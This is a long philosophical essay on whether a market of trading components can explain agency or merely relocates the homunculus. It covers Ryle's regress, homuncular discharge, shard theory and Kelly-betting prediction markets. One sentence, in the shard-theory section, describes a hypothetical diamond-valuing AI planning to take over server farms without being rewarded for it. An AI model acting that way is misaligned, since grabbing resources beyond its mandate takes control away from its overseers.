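# Does explaining agency by a market of traders only move the homunculus into the traders?

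## Market-built agents and the homunculus objection

A market-built agent is a system whose beliefs and actions result from trading among its parts. It has many small components, called traders, instead of one central reasoner. Each trader has a budget and a rule for placing bets or bids. The prices on this internal market serve as the system's beliefs, and in some designs the market also determines what the system does. The idea is attractive as an explanation of agency because it might show how a system that pursues goals can arise from parts that have no goals.

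The homunculus objection is a doubt about whether a market of traders can explain agency. A homunculus (Latin for "little man") is an inner part that already has the ability a theory is meant to explain. Traders on a stock exchange want money, weigh their chances and act on their conclusions. If the traders inside a market-built agent do the same, each of them is a small agent, and the theory has moved agency into the traders without explaining how it works.

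### A prediction market inside a system

The basic contract in a prediction market pays 1 if a named event occurs and 0 if it does not. Someone who gives rain a 70 per cent chance should pay up to 0.70 for a contract that pays 1 if it rains, so people read the contract's price as a probability. The market does not require human beings. One program can hold an account, compute a forecast from its inputs and place an order, while another collects the orders, sets the price and keeps the books.

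Suppose two traders, A and B, start with 10 units of money each. A's rule gives rain a probability of 0.8 every day, and B's gives it 0.4. Each trader splits all its money between contracts on rain and contracts on dry weather, in proportion to its forecast. A puts 8 units on rain and B puts 4, so 12 of the 20 units are on rain and the price of a rain contract is 0.60. At that price, A gets about 13.3 rain contracts and B about 6.7. If it rains, each rain contract pays 1 unit and the dry-weather contracts pay nothing, so A ends the day with about 13.3 units and B with 6.7. The next morning, the same two forecasts produce a price of 0.67 because A now has more money than B.

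In general, if trader *i* has wealth *wᵢ* and forecast *qᵢ*, the price under this betting rule is the average forecast weighted by wealth:

p = (w₁q₁ + w₂q₂ + …) / (w₁ + w₂ + …)

When the event occurs, each trader's wealth becomes *wᵢqᵢ / p*. This has the same form as Bayes' theorem, with the trader's share of the money as the prior probability. Settlement raises or lowers that share according to how strongly the trader predicted the event.

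The payoff rule, which decides who gains and who loses when the result comes in, can reward luck in the short run. On a dry day A's wealth would fall from 10 to 5 and B's would rise to 15, even if A were the better forecaster. But A's wealth relative to B's doubles on every rainy day and drops to a third on every dry one, so after ten days, eight of them rainy, A has about 28 times as much money as B and the price of rain is about 0.79. Neither trader has learned anything, since both forecasts are the same as on the first day. Only their influence on the price has changed. This process, in which traders that gain money gain influence and traders that lose it drop out, is called selection by wealth.

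In *Logical Induction* (2016), Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues built a more ambitious market inside a reasoner about mathematics. A share in a mathematical statement is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing otherwise, so a price of 50 cents means that the reasoner gives the statement even odds. A slow process proves theorems one after another, and the reasoner has to price statements before the proofs arrive. Prices count as good if no trading strategy that a computer can run efficiently can make unlimited profits from them while risking only a limited loss. Such prices are sensible in many ways. For example, if no efficient method predicts the late digits of π, the price of "the *n*th digit is a 7" settles near 10 cents. The traders are mathematical objects. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter treatment of the same theory, describes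 a trading strategy for a given day as a way of responding to that day's prices with orders to buy and sell.

A market of this kind only produces forecasts, in the form of prices. It might price rain at 0.79, but it doesn't decide whether to take an umbrella. Garrabrant and colleagues list this as a drawback of their algorithm, which makes no decisions, even about what to think about next. To get an agent, a designer has to connect the market to behaviour. One way is an action auction, in which traders bid for the right to choose the system's next action. Another is to let the system act on its own predictions, so that a high price on "the arm will rise" makes the arm rise. Richard Ngo's essay *agents as webs of beliefs* has a related aim, to treat beliefs, goals and actions as aspects of one phenomenon.

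### The homunculus argument

The standard example comes from theories of vision. Light forms an image on the retina, and nerves carry signals from it into the brain. A tempting account that ends with something in the brain looking at the resulting picture leaves the looking unexplained. Lancaster University's glossary entry *Homunculus problem* quotes the philosopher Daniel Dennett on this difficulty: if the little man watches his little screen "using the full powers of human vision", the theorist must then explain the little man's vision. Adding a second screen and a second viewer would only repeat the problem, and the entry compares the result to a set of Russian dolls. It also describes how popular books of the 1920s and 1930s pictured the brain as a set of offices where little men operate the machinery.

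Those office workers do more than watch, and the argument applies equally to the parts of a mind that are supposed to decide. The Principia Cybernetica Web, an online reference work on cybernetics (the study of control and communication in machines and living things), uses it against the idea of the mind as a control centre that takes in the situation and issues directions. That idea is meant to explain how a person reasons, but putting a smaller person who reasons inside the control centre "merely shifts the difficulty". This version of the argument threatens a market of traders because a trader, on a natural reading of the word, decides what to buy, even if it doesn't see anything.

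The homunculus objection applies when a theory explains an ability by relying on an inner part that already has that ability. A theory can still refer to inner parts that lack the ability, as theories of vision refer to the retina.

### Ryle's regress

Ryle (1949) made a closely related argument about intelligent action in *The Concept of Mind*. He attacked what he called the intellectualist legend, the view that doing something intelligently always takes two steps, considering the right rule and then carrying it out. On this view, a chef has to recite the recipe to himself before he can cook from it, and a chess player has to go over the relevant rules and maxims before he can make a good move.

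Ryle objected that considering a rule is itself something people do well or badly. If an act is intelligent only because an intelligent act of considering came before it, then that considering needs its own earlier act of considering, and so on without end, so nobody could ever begin. The problem arises when the thinker has to find the right rule. A man about to swim out to a drowning swimmer knows thousands of maxims, and something has to bring to mind one about rescue rather than a cooking recipe. If that something is a further act of reflecting on how to reflect, the regress has started. The problem arises again when the thinker applies the rule. A maxim is general and cannot mention every detail of the case, so using it takes good sense that the maxim does not supply, which is why a soldier who endorses every strategic principle in Clausewitz may still make a poor general.

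Ryle concluded that an act is intelligent because of how a person performs it, for instance with a readiness to notice and correct mistakes, and not because a hidden act comes before it.

Kremer (2017), in *Ryle’s “Intellectualist Legend” in Historical Context*, finds an early reply to the regress argument in a paper that Ian Gallie read in 1948. If the intellectualist means only that intelligent practical acts do in fact result from intelligent thinking, then that thinking may have some other source, and no regress follows. Jerry Fodor and later Jason Stanley made much the same move when they put automatic mechanisms, which are not themselves intelligent, behind the intelligent thinking. The regress argument therefore has force only against the stronger claim that an act's being intelligent *consists in* its having an intelligent act behind it. Gallie thought that claim too silly to be worth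 refuting. Kremer answers that Ryle did mean to attack something like it, and that philosophers including G. F. Stout and Susan Stebbing had defended positions very close to it.

Explaining an ability by a chain of inner acts is not a problem if the chain ends in something that lacks that ability. A theorist who explains agency by a market can hope to end the chain with the traders, but success depends on whether the traders are themselves agents.

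### When a regress is vicious

An endless series is not a fault in itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinite Regress Arguments* gives the example that every natural number has a successor, which troubles almost nobody because there was never any reason to think that the numbers run out. Philosophers call a regress vicious when it gives a reason to reject the theory that produces it. That reason is sometimes a hidden contradiction, but with homunculi it is that the theory fails to explain what it was introduced to explain.

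The encyclopedia illustrates this kind of failure with a bag of sugar. Anne has no sugar and borrows a bag from Breanna, who borrowed it from Craig, who borrowed it from Devi, and so on without end. Each loan explains how one person got the bag, but the whole chain doesn't explain why there is a bag to lend. Ricki Bliss, whose work the entry discusses, concludes more generally that a regress may explain why each member of a series has some property without explaining how anything has it at all. Whether the regress is vicious depends on which of those a theorist set out to explain. Positing an inner viewer gives an answer of sorts to why a particular person sees, but it doesn't explain how there can be such a thing as seeing.

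The objection therefore depends little on the regress being infinite. One little man whose sight is unexplained leaves the general problem of sight as unsolved as an endless series of little men would. Likewise, if a market theory is meant to explain how goals are possible, a single layer of traders with unexplained goals is enough for the objection to apply, even if those traders do not contain smaller markets.

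Bob Hale's distinction between transmissive and non-transmissive explanations, also covered in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, limits the objection. A transmissive explanation accounts for one thing's having a property by relying on the fact that another thing has it. For example, explaining that someone has a bag of sugar because she borrowed it from Breanna is transmissive, since Breanna had to have the bag to lend it. In a non-transmissive explanation, the second thing may well have the property, but the explanation does not depend on that. A market's traders might be human employees with ambitions. If the account of the system uses only the orders they send, and a lookup table sending the same orders would do as well, their ambitions are not part of the explanation. So finding a goal inside a trader does not by itself show that the theory contains a homunculus.

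### Goal-directedness and search

Talk of agents and of wanting conflates two things that can occur separately. One is goal-directedness. The working definition of goal-directedness here is a system's tendency to bring about an outcome, adjusting what it does when circumstances change. A thermostat set to 20 degrees is goal-directed in a very simple way. It turns the heating on when an open window cools the room and keeps it off when the sun warms the room. Ryle remarked that we do not call a well-regulated clock intelligent for keeping good time, because meeting a standard is not the same as applying one. An ordinary clock is not even goal-directed, because if someone pushes its hands an hour forward, nothing in the mechanism pushes them back.

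Search means generating and comparing options to find one that meets a standard. The thermostat closes a switch when the temperature falls below the setting, without comparing ten minutes of heating with twenty, so it does not search. Abram Demski's essay *Selection vs Control* draws a similar line between selection processes, which look through possibilities, and control processes such as the thermostat. He quotes an earlier definition that excludes the thermostat because it counts a system as an optimizer only if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an explicitly represented objective. Demski prefers to call both kinds of process optimization, while insisting that they are very different in type.

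Search can also occur without goal-directedness. A chess program might list the twenty legal opening moves, score each by how many squares the pieces would then control, and print the best. It compares options by a standard, but it does not play the move, and if its user ignores the advice and loses a queen, it does nothing to recover. Connecting the same program to a mechanical arm and running it again every turn makes the combined machine modestly goal-directed, even though the search is unchanged, because the machine now responds to whatever the opponent does with a move that scores well.

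A trader could resemble any of these devices. It might compare possible bets and choose the one from which it expects the most profit. It might shift its bets after losses in a way that tends to restore its wealth, without comparing options. Or it might always apply one formula, like the two rain forecasters. Words like "bet", "bid" and "profit" do not settle which kind of trader it is, because they come from exchanges full of people who want money, but a designer can also use them for a component that wants nothing. For each design, we therefore have to examine the mechanism to determine whether the market account describes traders that already want something.

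## The objection, premise by premise

No critic appears to have published the homunculus objection against markets of traders specifically. The version below is a reconstruction that applies the general objection to a market that is supposed to explain agency.

1. A theory of agency has to explain why a system picks its actions because of the outcomes they bring.
2. The market theory explains this by citing traders that pick their trades because of the profit they bring.
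3. Picking trades for their profit is the same kind of capacity as picking actions for their outcomes.
4. If an explanation gives a system's parts the very capacity in question, it leaves that capacity unexplained.

It follows that the market theory leaves agency unexplained.

Premise 1 defines the subject, and its key word is "because". A rat that presses a lever because food arrives will eventually stop pressing if the food stops. A stone that rolls downhill also reaches an outcome, but nothing that happens at the bottom makes it roll.

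Premise 2 is true of some market designs and false of others. It describes a profit-seeking trader, which chooses its bets because it expects them to raise its wealth. The two rain forecasters in the earlier example bet by formula, and each would keep doing so even if it lost money every day. A forecaster that has grown rich does have its influence because its past bets were profitable, but premise 2 is about how a trader chooses its bets, and the forecaster never chose one for the sake of profit.

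### Goals and search

The phrase "picking actions because of the outcomes they bring" can refer to goal-directedness or to search, so the argument has two versions. In the goal version, the theory has to explain goal-directedness, and the objector points out that the traders already aim at profit. In the search version, the theory has to explain search, and the objector points out that the traders already compare trades.

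A trader can fall under the goal version alone. For example, a trader might bid for the right to act and lower its next bid by one unit whenever it has paid more than the action earned. If actions earn 4 units and the trader starts by bidding 6, it loses 2 units, then 1, and then breaks even, as long as it keeps winning. If earnings later drop to 3, it loses 1 unit and then bids 3. This trader protects its money when conditions change, so it is goal-directed in the way a thermostat is, but it never compares one bid with another. A theorist could therefore use such traders to explain how search arises without circularity, but not to explain goal-directedness.

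The search version applies to fewer traders. A trader that compares possible trades and then places the best one usually falls under both versions, because it acts on the result of its search and acts differently when prices change.

The two versions also differ in how much they damage the market theory. A thermostat's goal-directedness isn't mysterious, since a strip of metal that bends as it warms is enough to produce it. A market theorist can therefore admit that traders have goals of that sort without weakening the theory much. Admitting that traders search is a bigger problem, because comparing options by their consequences is a large part of what people want a theory of agency to explain.

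### A parallel complaint about shard theory

The closest published parallel concerns shard theory, Alex Turner and Quintin Pope's view of minds that learn from reward. On this view, a trained mind is a set of competing learned dispositions, called shards. Each shard becomes active in certain situations and pushes behaviour in a direction that led to reward in the past.

In an example from shard theory, a baby that has tasted juice develops a juice shard, which starts as a reflex to grab juice it can see. One day the baby happens to turn around, finds juice behind it and drinks, and the reward strengthens the turning as well as the grabbing. Over time the shard begins to use what the baby has learned about where things are. When several shards favor different plans, the baby has to settle on one, and the theory treats this as a kind of bidding. Shards are therefore similar to traders, although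 they don't exchange money.

Richard Ngo complained in an online discussion that shard theorists ignore the most interesting question, which is how rational agents emerge from collections of shards. Supporters of the theory had written that most shards are optimizers only to the extent that a bacterium or a thermostat is one. Ngo wanted an account of the steps from such simple dispositions to something that pursues goals by planning.

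Another participant agreed and came very close to making the homunculus objection. In this commenter's description, shard theory begins with simple rules such as "if a diamond is nearby, go to it" and ends with shards that have their own beliefs and desires and negotiate with one another. The theory does not explain the stages in between, and the commenter suggested that it had therefore reproduced the original problem inside the head.

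Turner accepted that there was a substantial gap, but he denied ignoring Ngo's question. He had been working on pseudocode, an informal outline of a program, for how shards might plan. A footnote in Turner's *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* indicates the sort of answer he favours. The essay describes a hypothetical AI that training has led to value diamonds. Its planner proposes a rough plan, its world model predicts the consequences, and its diamond shard alters the plan to get more diamonds. Such an AI could plan to take over server farms even if nobody had ever rewarded it for doing that. Turner adds that this general intelligence still consists of "streams of interwoven heuristics", much as a rock consists of atoms.

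The comparison with the rock shows where the explanation should end, but not the steps that lead there. Few people would doubt that a working planner consists of simpler operations. The commenter complained that shard theorists had not identified those operations, which can be a fair complaint even if there is no infinite regress.

The objection to shard theory differs from the numbered argument in one way. Shard theorists start with dispositions too simple to count as agents, so the charge against them is that agency appears partway through without an explanation, whereas in a market of profit-seeking traders the parts would be agents from the beginning.

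### When clever parts explain something

Under premise 4, any explanation that gives the parts the capacity in question fails. The Principia Cybernetica Web illustrates the idea with a recipe for cake that lists cake as an ingredient, from which nobody could learn to make cake. But a trifle recipe that lists cake may be a good one. Listing cake is a flaw only if the cook wants to learn how to make cake.

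Sober (1982), in *Why Must Homunculi Be So Stupid?*, makes a similar point about explanation in general. An organism may be able to digest food because parasites in its gut do the digesting, and a biologist who discovers the parasites has learned something about that organism. Sober then imagines surgeons who find that intelligent little men inside a patient connect his inputs to his outputs. This explanation is wildly false of real people, but it isn't empty, because the discovery would explain how the patient avoids walking into walls and keeps up a clever conversation.

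As with the borrowed bag of sugar, though, this explains only the particular case. On Sober's view, clever homunculi can explain why a man sees a page now, but not what seeing is.

The same holds for a market. Suppose a greenhouse heater comes on because a trader that expected frost outbid one that did not. The bidding explains why the heater came on, even if both traders are people who want money, but it doesn't explain what it is to choose something for the sake of an outcome.

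Premise 4 is therefore too strong. It is plausible if limited to explanations of what a capacity is, or of how anything can have it. The argument still works with this change as long as premise 1 requires an explanation of that kind, and a theory meant to show how agency arises from parts without goals does seem meant to provide one.

### The discharge defence

The usual defence of inner agents accepts that a part may have some ability, as long as it has less than the whole. The theorist then "discharges the homunculus", as philosophers call it, by replacing that part with simpler ones, and those with simpler ones still, until the last parts need no ability of the relevant kind.

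In a 1961 passage that Nizami quotes and attacks in *Reductionism ad absurdum* (2017), the psychologist Fred Attneave argued that a regress arises only if "we try to make the homunculus do everything". If some of the work happens outside the homunculus, he has less to do. He could even contain a smaller homunculus, as long as each one has some function that the next one in lacks. If the outermost homunculus has ten functions and each step inwards removes at least one, the series contains at most ten homunculi.

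*Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* (Searle 1990) illustrates the steps with an arithmetical example, although Searle rejects the defence. In it, a machine multiplies six by eight. At the top level, we can imagine a homunculus that knows how to multiply. We can replace it with one that only knows how to add, which gets 48 by adding six to itself seven times. We can replace that one with others that cannot add in the ordinary way but can convert numerals into binary notation, which uses only 0 and 1, and follow a simple procedure for handling the symbols. At the bottom level, each part only prints a zero or erases a one. A two-position switch can do that, so no homunculus remains.

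Sober says that Attneave, Jerry Fodor and Daniel Dennett argued along these lines, and he sums up their position as "Homunculi are all right, if they are stupid." Fodor's version appeared in *Psychological Explanation* (1968) and Dennett's in *Brainstorms* (1978). In *Competition in the brain* (2008), Dennett recalls it as the classic strategy of early artificial intelligence, which replaced the little man with a committee. The strategy came to be known as homuncular functionalism. Functionalism is the view that something is a belief or a desire because of the job it does in the system, whatever it is made of. William Lycan, who defended the homuncular version in 1981, compared the levels of a mind with those of a body, in which organs consist of tissues and tissues consist of cells.

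### Critics of discharge

Anthony Kenny, who named the homunculus fallacy in 1971, objected to describing parts of people, or electrical systems, in words that belong to whole human beings. Wittgenstein had held that only a living human being, or something that behaves like one, can see or be blind, and Kenny thought that psychologists and computer experts ignored this at their peril. They defended the habit as a harmless way of teaching, but Kenny thought it led to confused reasoning. Making the homunculi stupid doesn't answer his objection. A committee of very simple homunculi still "remembers" and "decides", so its members would be open to the same objection.

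A market theorist can reply to Kenny by rewriting the explanation without psychological terms. "The trader thinks rain is underpriced and wants to profit" might become "the component sends a buy order whenever the price is below 0.80". If the new version explains as much as the old one, the human vocabulary was only a convenience. If nobody can describe what the trader does without mentioning what it wants, Kenny's complaint holds, and premise 2 is probably also true of that trader.

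Nizami argues that Attneave's series of little men fails on its own terms. If the second-smallest man controls two functions and the smallest man, inside him, takes over one, the second-smallest controls only the other. Nizami claims that the same effect spreads up the series, so all the controllers have equal responsibilities and none is stupider than the next.

This argument seems to fail, because the outer man does one job himself and relies on the inner man for the other. The outer man therefore has two functions available to him and the inner man has only one, and Attneave needed no greater difference than that.

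Nizami also points out that neurons do not sit inside other neurons. The lateral geniculate nucleus, part of the mammalian visual system, receives signals from at least six other parts of the nervous system, which is hard to reconcile with a set of nested controllers. This is a fair objection to a literal reading of Attneave, but a weak one to a market, because its traders operate side by side.

Nizami's deeper disagreement is about intentionality, the property of being about something, as a belief can be about the weather. He holds that Attneave and Dennett fail because they try to reduce intentionality to things that lack it, and he prefers to speak of the mind as emerging from the brain. Defenders of discharge think the reduction is possible, so this part of his case only restates the dispute.

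Searle's criticism is more serious because it concerns the bottom of the chain. The voltages in a circuit are physical facts, but he argues that one voltage counts as a 0 and another as a 1 only because someone interprets them that way. So even after the theorist has removed every homunculus inside the system, one remains outside it. This causes no trouble for an ordinary computer, because the user does the interpreting, but a brain has no user. Searle compares asking how the visual system computes distance to asking how a nail computes how far to travel into a board. We can describe either as computing, but in his view neither does so by its own nature.

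In a market, the corresponding question is what makes a stored number count as a trader's wealth. The theorist can answer that a larger number lets the trader move the price further, even if nobody thinks of it as money. Searle would presumably reply that the voltages produce this effect and that "money" is only our description of them.

However, whether anyone describes a system as computing may not matter much to the question of goals. A thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees whether or not anyone regards it as computing. And if Searle is right, his argument counts equally against every theory that the brain is a computer, so it gives no special reason to doubt that a market could explain agency.

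### A test for traders

The discharge defence suggests two questions about any market design. Do the traders need less ability than the whole system? And does the chain of simpler and simpler parts end in parts that need none?

A trading floor of human employees fails this test. Each employee can do at least as much as the system they form, and the market theory does not explain how a person comes to want money.

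A simple profit-seeking program can pass. Suppose that a contract on rain costs 0.60, a contract on dry weather costs 0.40, and the program's forecast gives rain a probability of 0.80. It considers three options:

- Buying a rain contract has an expected profit of 0.80 − 0.60 = 0.20.
- Buying a dry-weather contract has an expected profit of 0.20 − 0.40 = −0.20.
- Doing nothing has an expected profit of 0.

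The program picks the largest of these numbers and buys a rain contract. It has searched its options and chosen a bet for its expected profit, so premise 2 is true of it. But it only had to subtract and compare numbers, which electronic circuits can do. The forecast also needs an explanation. If it came from a human meteorologist, the chain would not have ended yet.

Traders can thus be small agents without starting a regress. That does not rescue the market theory, because it also matters where in the chain the capacity first appears. In the arithmetical example, parts that can only add are arranged so that together they multiply, so the arrangement explains multiplication. In the weather example, the ability to choose for the sake of an outcome first appears inside a single trader, when subtraction and comparison combine. If an engineer connected that trader's program to a heater and had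 it compare predicted temperatures instead of predicted profits, it would be a small agent without a market.

The program would then explain how a system can have a goal, and the market would explain at most how small agents combine into a larger one. For the market itself to explain goals, the traders must lack goals and the trading must produce them. This requirement is stricter than discharge, and it seems to be the one that matters for the homunculus objection.

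A capable part may also exist outside the traders. Nizami quotes the cognitive scientist Allen Newell's 1980 complaint that many models of the mind rely on an intelligent agent, "usually off stage", to do the difficult work, and that their designers have merely renamed it the executive. The component of a market that collects the bids and chooses a winner deserves the same suspicion. It needs almost no ability if it only picks the larger of two numbers, but if it has to judge which bid would serve the system best, it is the kind of executive Newell had in mind, however simple the traders are.

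### One aim for every trader

Premise 3 treats pursuing profit and pursuing outcomes as the same kind of capacity. One reason to doubt this is that profit-seeking traders all have the same goal, money, whatever the whole system pursues.

An internal market could control a greenhouse by paying traders whose actions bring the temperature closer to 20 degrees. If the designer changes the payoff rule to reward 25 degrees instead, the greenhouse should eventually settle at 25, provided the market works well. The traders want money both before and after the change, so the target temperature is not a small copy of something each trader wants. The little man in the theory of vision, by contrast, looks at the same scene as the person whose sight he is supposed to explain.

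Dennett later adopted a view of the brain with the same feature. In 2008 he announced that he had changed his mind about how to handle the homunculus. According to a passage in Man Without Qualities' *Neuronal marketplace* (2008), his reason was that he had ended the series of homunculi at least one step too early. He suggested that most cells in the body resemble the sterile worker ants in a colony, which do routine jobs with little competition, but that brain cells have to compete in a marketplace for the energy and raw materials they need to thrive.

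Whatever a single cell wants, it is very different from wanting to finish a poem. If Dennett is right, a person's neurons compete for the same supplies whether the person is writing a poem or robbing a bank. He compared neurons with their single-celled ancestors, and he put "want" in quotation marks when he asked what a neuron could want.

A market can therefore explain why a system has one goal and not another without relying on traders that already have that goal. But a trader that wants money still has a goal, so the theory may still rely on traders with goals to explain why the system has any goal at all, and the objection requires only that.

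Even the point about content has a limit. A sophisticated trader in the greenhouse might work out that warmth is profitable and plan to keep the place warm. Money would still be its final aim, but it would also aim for 20 degrees as a means to money. A trader that only compares prices with forecasts has no such plan. The more a profit-seeking trader understands about how it earns its money, the more closely its plans will resemble the behaviour that the theory is meant to explain.

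### Four possible answers

A defender of the market theory can deny premise 2 by building the market from traders that do not choose their bets for profit, such as traders that apply a fixed formula. The defender must then show that the whole system still pursues something and that no hidden executive chooses for it. This answer may work against only one version of the argument, because the trader that lowers its bid after a loss makes premise 2 false if the premise is about search but leaves it true if the premise is about goals.

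Denying premise 3 requires a difference in kind between seeking profit and pursuing outcomes. The fact that all the traders share one aim shows only that the two goals differ in content. The defender could add that a trader has just a few possible orders and a single number to increase, whereas a whole agent must deal with an open-ended world. But this looks like a difference of degree. It helps with discharge, since the traders need less ability than the whole, but it only weakly supports the claim that they have no agency at all.

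A defender can also restrict premise 4, as Sober's distinction allows. The market would then explain particular actions, and perhaps why the system has one goal rather than another, but not what it is to have a goal. That may be enough for an engineer who wants to predict or redesign a system, but it would not show how agency can arise where there was none.

The last option is to accept the conclusion. Some theorists openly assume that an agent's parts have goals and try to explain how those parts combine into a larger agent. The homunculus objection does not refute their theories, because these theorists never claimed to explain where goals come from.

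## Traders that follow fixed betting rules

The most direct way to deny premise 2 is to build the market from fixed-rule traders. A fixed-rule trader turns its inputs into bets by an unchanging rule that neither represents profit nor compares options. The two rain forecasters were fixed-rule traders. In *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012) worked out what happens in a market where every trader bets as the forecasters did. They wanted to know how the market's price compares with the forecasts of its best trader, not just its average one.

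### The Kelly rule and Bayes' theorem

The Kelly criterion is a formula for how much money to stake on a favourable bet. Suppose a contract costs *p* and pays 1 if an event occurs, and a trader's forecast probability for the event is *q*. If *q* is higher than *p*, the trader stakes the fraction (*q* − *p*) / (1 − *p*) of its wealth on the event. If *q* is lower, it stakes (*p* − *q*) / *p* against it. With a forecast of 0.8 and a price of 0.5, it stakes 60 per cent of its wealth on the event and keeps the rest as cash.

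The rain forecasters' rule is equivalent to the Kelly rule, though it looks different. A trader that splits 1 unit of money in proportion to a forecast of 0.8 spends 0.8 on Yes contracts and 0.2 on No contracts. If each contract is priced at 0.50, the trader gets 1.6 Yes contracts and 0.4 No contracts. A Yes contract and a No contract together always pay 1, so 0.4 of each is as good as 0.4 in cash. The remaining 1.2 Yes contracts cost 0.6, which is the Kelly stake.

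As in the rain market, the price is the average forecast weighted by wealth. Let *wᵢ* be trader *i*'s share of all the money, so that the shares add up to 1. Trader *i* spends *wᵢqᵢ* on Yes contracts. If the event occurs, the holders of those contracts receive all the money in the market, which is 1 unit. Each contract pays 1, so the traders' Yes holdings must add up to exactly one contract. Its price *p* is therefore the total the traders spent on Yes, which is the sum of all the *wᵢqᵢ*.

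At that price, trader *i* buys *wᵢqᵢ* / *p* Yes contracts. If the outcome is Yes, each contract pays 1, so this is also the trader's new share of the money. If it is No, the same reasoning gives a share of *wᵢ*(1 − *qᵢ*) / (1 − *p*).

These are the Bayesian updates of someone who thinks that exactly one of the forecasts is the true probability of the event, and who gives forecast *i* a prior probability of *wᵢ*. For this person, *p* is the overall probability of a Yes, and *wᵢqᵢ* / *p* is the probability that forecast *i* is the true one after seeing a Yes.

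Take three traders with equal wealth that always forecast 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, and suppose the event occurs twice in a row.

| | Share at the start | After one Yes | After two Yeses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trader that always forecasts 0.8 | 0.333 | 0.533 | 0.688 |
| Trader that always forecasts 0.5 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.269 |
| Trader that always forecasts 0.2 | 0.333 | 0.133 | 0.043 |
| Price of the next Yes contract | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.69 |

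The first settlement multiplies the top trader's share by 0.8 / 0.50 and the bottom trader's by 0.2 / 0.50. The second uses the new price, so the top trader's share becomes 0.533 × 0.8 / 0.62, or 0.688. If the second outcome had been No, the price would have returned to 0.50 but the shares would have remained unequal, with the middle trader holding about 44 per cent of the wealth and the other two 28 per cent each. That split is sensible because the middle trader's forecast fits one Yes and one No best.

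None of the traders wanted anything and, as with the rain forecasters, none of them learned anything, yet the price moved as a careful observer's opinion would have.

Beygelzimer and colleagues also prove that such a market cannot do much worse than its best member. They score a forecaster by adding up ln(1 / probability) for each actual outcome, which penalizes confident mistakes heavily. The market's total penalty never exceeds trader *i*'s by more than ln(1 / *wᵢ*), where *wᵢ* is that trader's starting share of the money. For three traders with equal starting shares, the limit is ln 3, or about 1.10. In the example, the market's penalty after two rounds is 1.17 and the best trader's is 0.45, a gap of 0.72. The bound holds because a trader's share grows exactly as its lead over the market grows, and that share cannot exceed 100%. It therefore holds even if an adversary chooses the outcomes.

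In one of their simulations, 100 traders started with equal wealth and forecasts drawn at random between 0 and 1. The event had a true probability of 0.5, which no trader was told, and over 150 rounds the price closely followed the observed frequency. After 15 rounds, in ten of which the event occurred, traders with forecasts near two-thirds were the richest. The distribution of wealth across forecasts matched the curve that Bayes' theorem gives for ten successes in 15 trials, if every probability was equally likely at the outset. These results came entirely from transfers of money between traders, because "individual beliefs remain fixed".

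This passes the stricter test that the discharge defence led to, at least for one capacity. The market learns from experience and its traders do not, just as parts that could only add were able, together, to multiply. But the market needs a suitable forecast to promote. If the event occurred 95 per cent of the time, the price in the three-trader market would settle near 0.8. The 100 random forecasts did better because they covered the range.

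### A rule derived from an aim

An objector can argue that a trader that bets by the Kelly rule is trying to make its wealth grow as fast as possible, so premise 2 is true of it after all. Beygelzimer and colleagues derive the Kelly stake as the one that maximises the expected logarithm of a trader's wealth, which is also the one that makes wealth grow fastest over many bets. They describe every trader in their market as optimising.

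But a rule can be justified by an aim that its follower lacks. A traffic engineer might calculate that switching a set of lights every 40 seconds minimises the average delay. The timer only counts to 40, and no part of it represents delay. Similarly, the mathematician does the maximising when deriving the trader's rule, and the trader only follows the instruction to put 80 per cent of its money on Yes and 20 per cent on No.

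Under the original payoff rule, the fixed-rule trader places the same bets as a trader that recalculates its stake each time to maximise expected log wealth, so the two are easy to confuse. Changing the payoff rule would distinguish them by their behaviour, however anyone describes them. Suppose the designer makes a Yes contract pay only 0.50 while its price stays at 0.60. The recalculating trader would stop buying the contract, because it could no longer earn back its price. The fixed-rule trader would keep placing the same bets and lose money every round, ending with 0.67 after a Yes and 0.50 after a No for each unit of money it started the round with.

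The objector might say that the aim has only moved to the designer, who chose the Kelly rule because it makes traders rich. The designer would then be another capable agent "off stage", in Newell's phrase. But the designer could instead fill the market with many staking rules, including foolish ones, and selection by wealth should eventually favour the Kelly rule. Beygelzimer and colleagues note that, in the long run, a Kelly bettor almost certainly becomes richer than an otherwise identical trader that stakes its money differently. I give this reply more weight than the traffic lights, although it works only over many rounds, and someone or something still has to supply the payoff rule.

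A fixed rule can also use the market price as an input. In fractional Kelly betting, a trader stakes only part of the Kelly amount. Beygelzimer and colleagues show that this is the same as betting the full amount on a weighted average of the trader's own forecast and the price. For example, a trader who stakes a fifth of the Kelly amount, with a forecast of 0.8 and a price of 0.50, bets as if its forecast were 0.56. In a simulated market of 100 fractional Kelly traders, the price kept fluctuating, and it matched a running frequency in which each past round counted for 4 per cent less than the one after it. Changing the staking rule therefore made the price depend more on recent rounds, again without any trader remembering them.

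A theoretical result makes the profit-seeking alternative look less attractive. Perfectly rational traders who know that the others are rational should all defer to the price, since it already reflects everyone's information, and so they would have no reason to trade. A market that pools forecasts needs traders that keep betting on their own forecasts, and a fixed rule guarantees this.

Beygelzimer and colleagues also propose a method for learning what fraction to stake. A trader that used it would no longer have a fixed rule, because it would change how it bets in response to results. Depending on the details, it might be goal-directed in the way a thermostat is, like the trader that lowers its bid after a loss.

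### Profit as a filter and profit as an aim

Economists faced the same issue with firms long before anyone applied it to the parts of a mind. Alchian (1950) argued in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* that an economy selects the firms that make a profit, however they came to make it, and that firms with losses disappear. Profit therefore filters firms whether or not the people in them aim for it.

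Alchian illustrated the point with thousands of travellers who leave Chicago by roads they pick at random. Only one road has petrol stations. An economist who knows which one can predict that after a while only the travellers on that road will still be moving, even though none of them looked for it. An onlooker might call them wise. If the petrol stations move to another road, the travellers stranded there start moving again, and the pattern of traffic changes although no traveller has changed course.

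Alchian gave a more realistic case in which wages rise and every businessman tells a researcher that he has not adjusted his labour force. Firms that happen to use less labour now have lower costs than their competitors, so more of them survive, and the average firm uses less labour, just as if owners had responded to the wage. He concluded that individual motivation and foresight, "while sufficient, are not necessary".

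Fixed-rule traders are in the same position as these firms. If the event in the three-trader market changed from common to rare, none of the traders would change its forecast, but money would move back to the one that always says 0.2. After two Yeses, the top trader has 16 times as much money as the bottom one. Each No cuts that ratio to a quarter, so two Noes make them equal again. After twenty Yeses, it would take twenty Noes, so the filter takes longer to reverse the more evidence it has accumulated.

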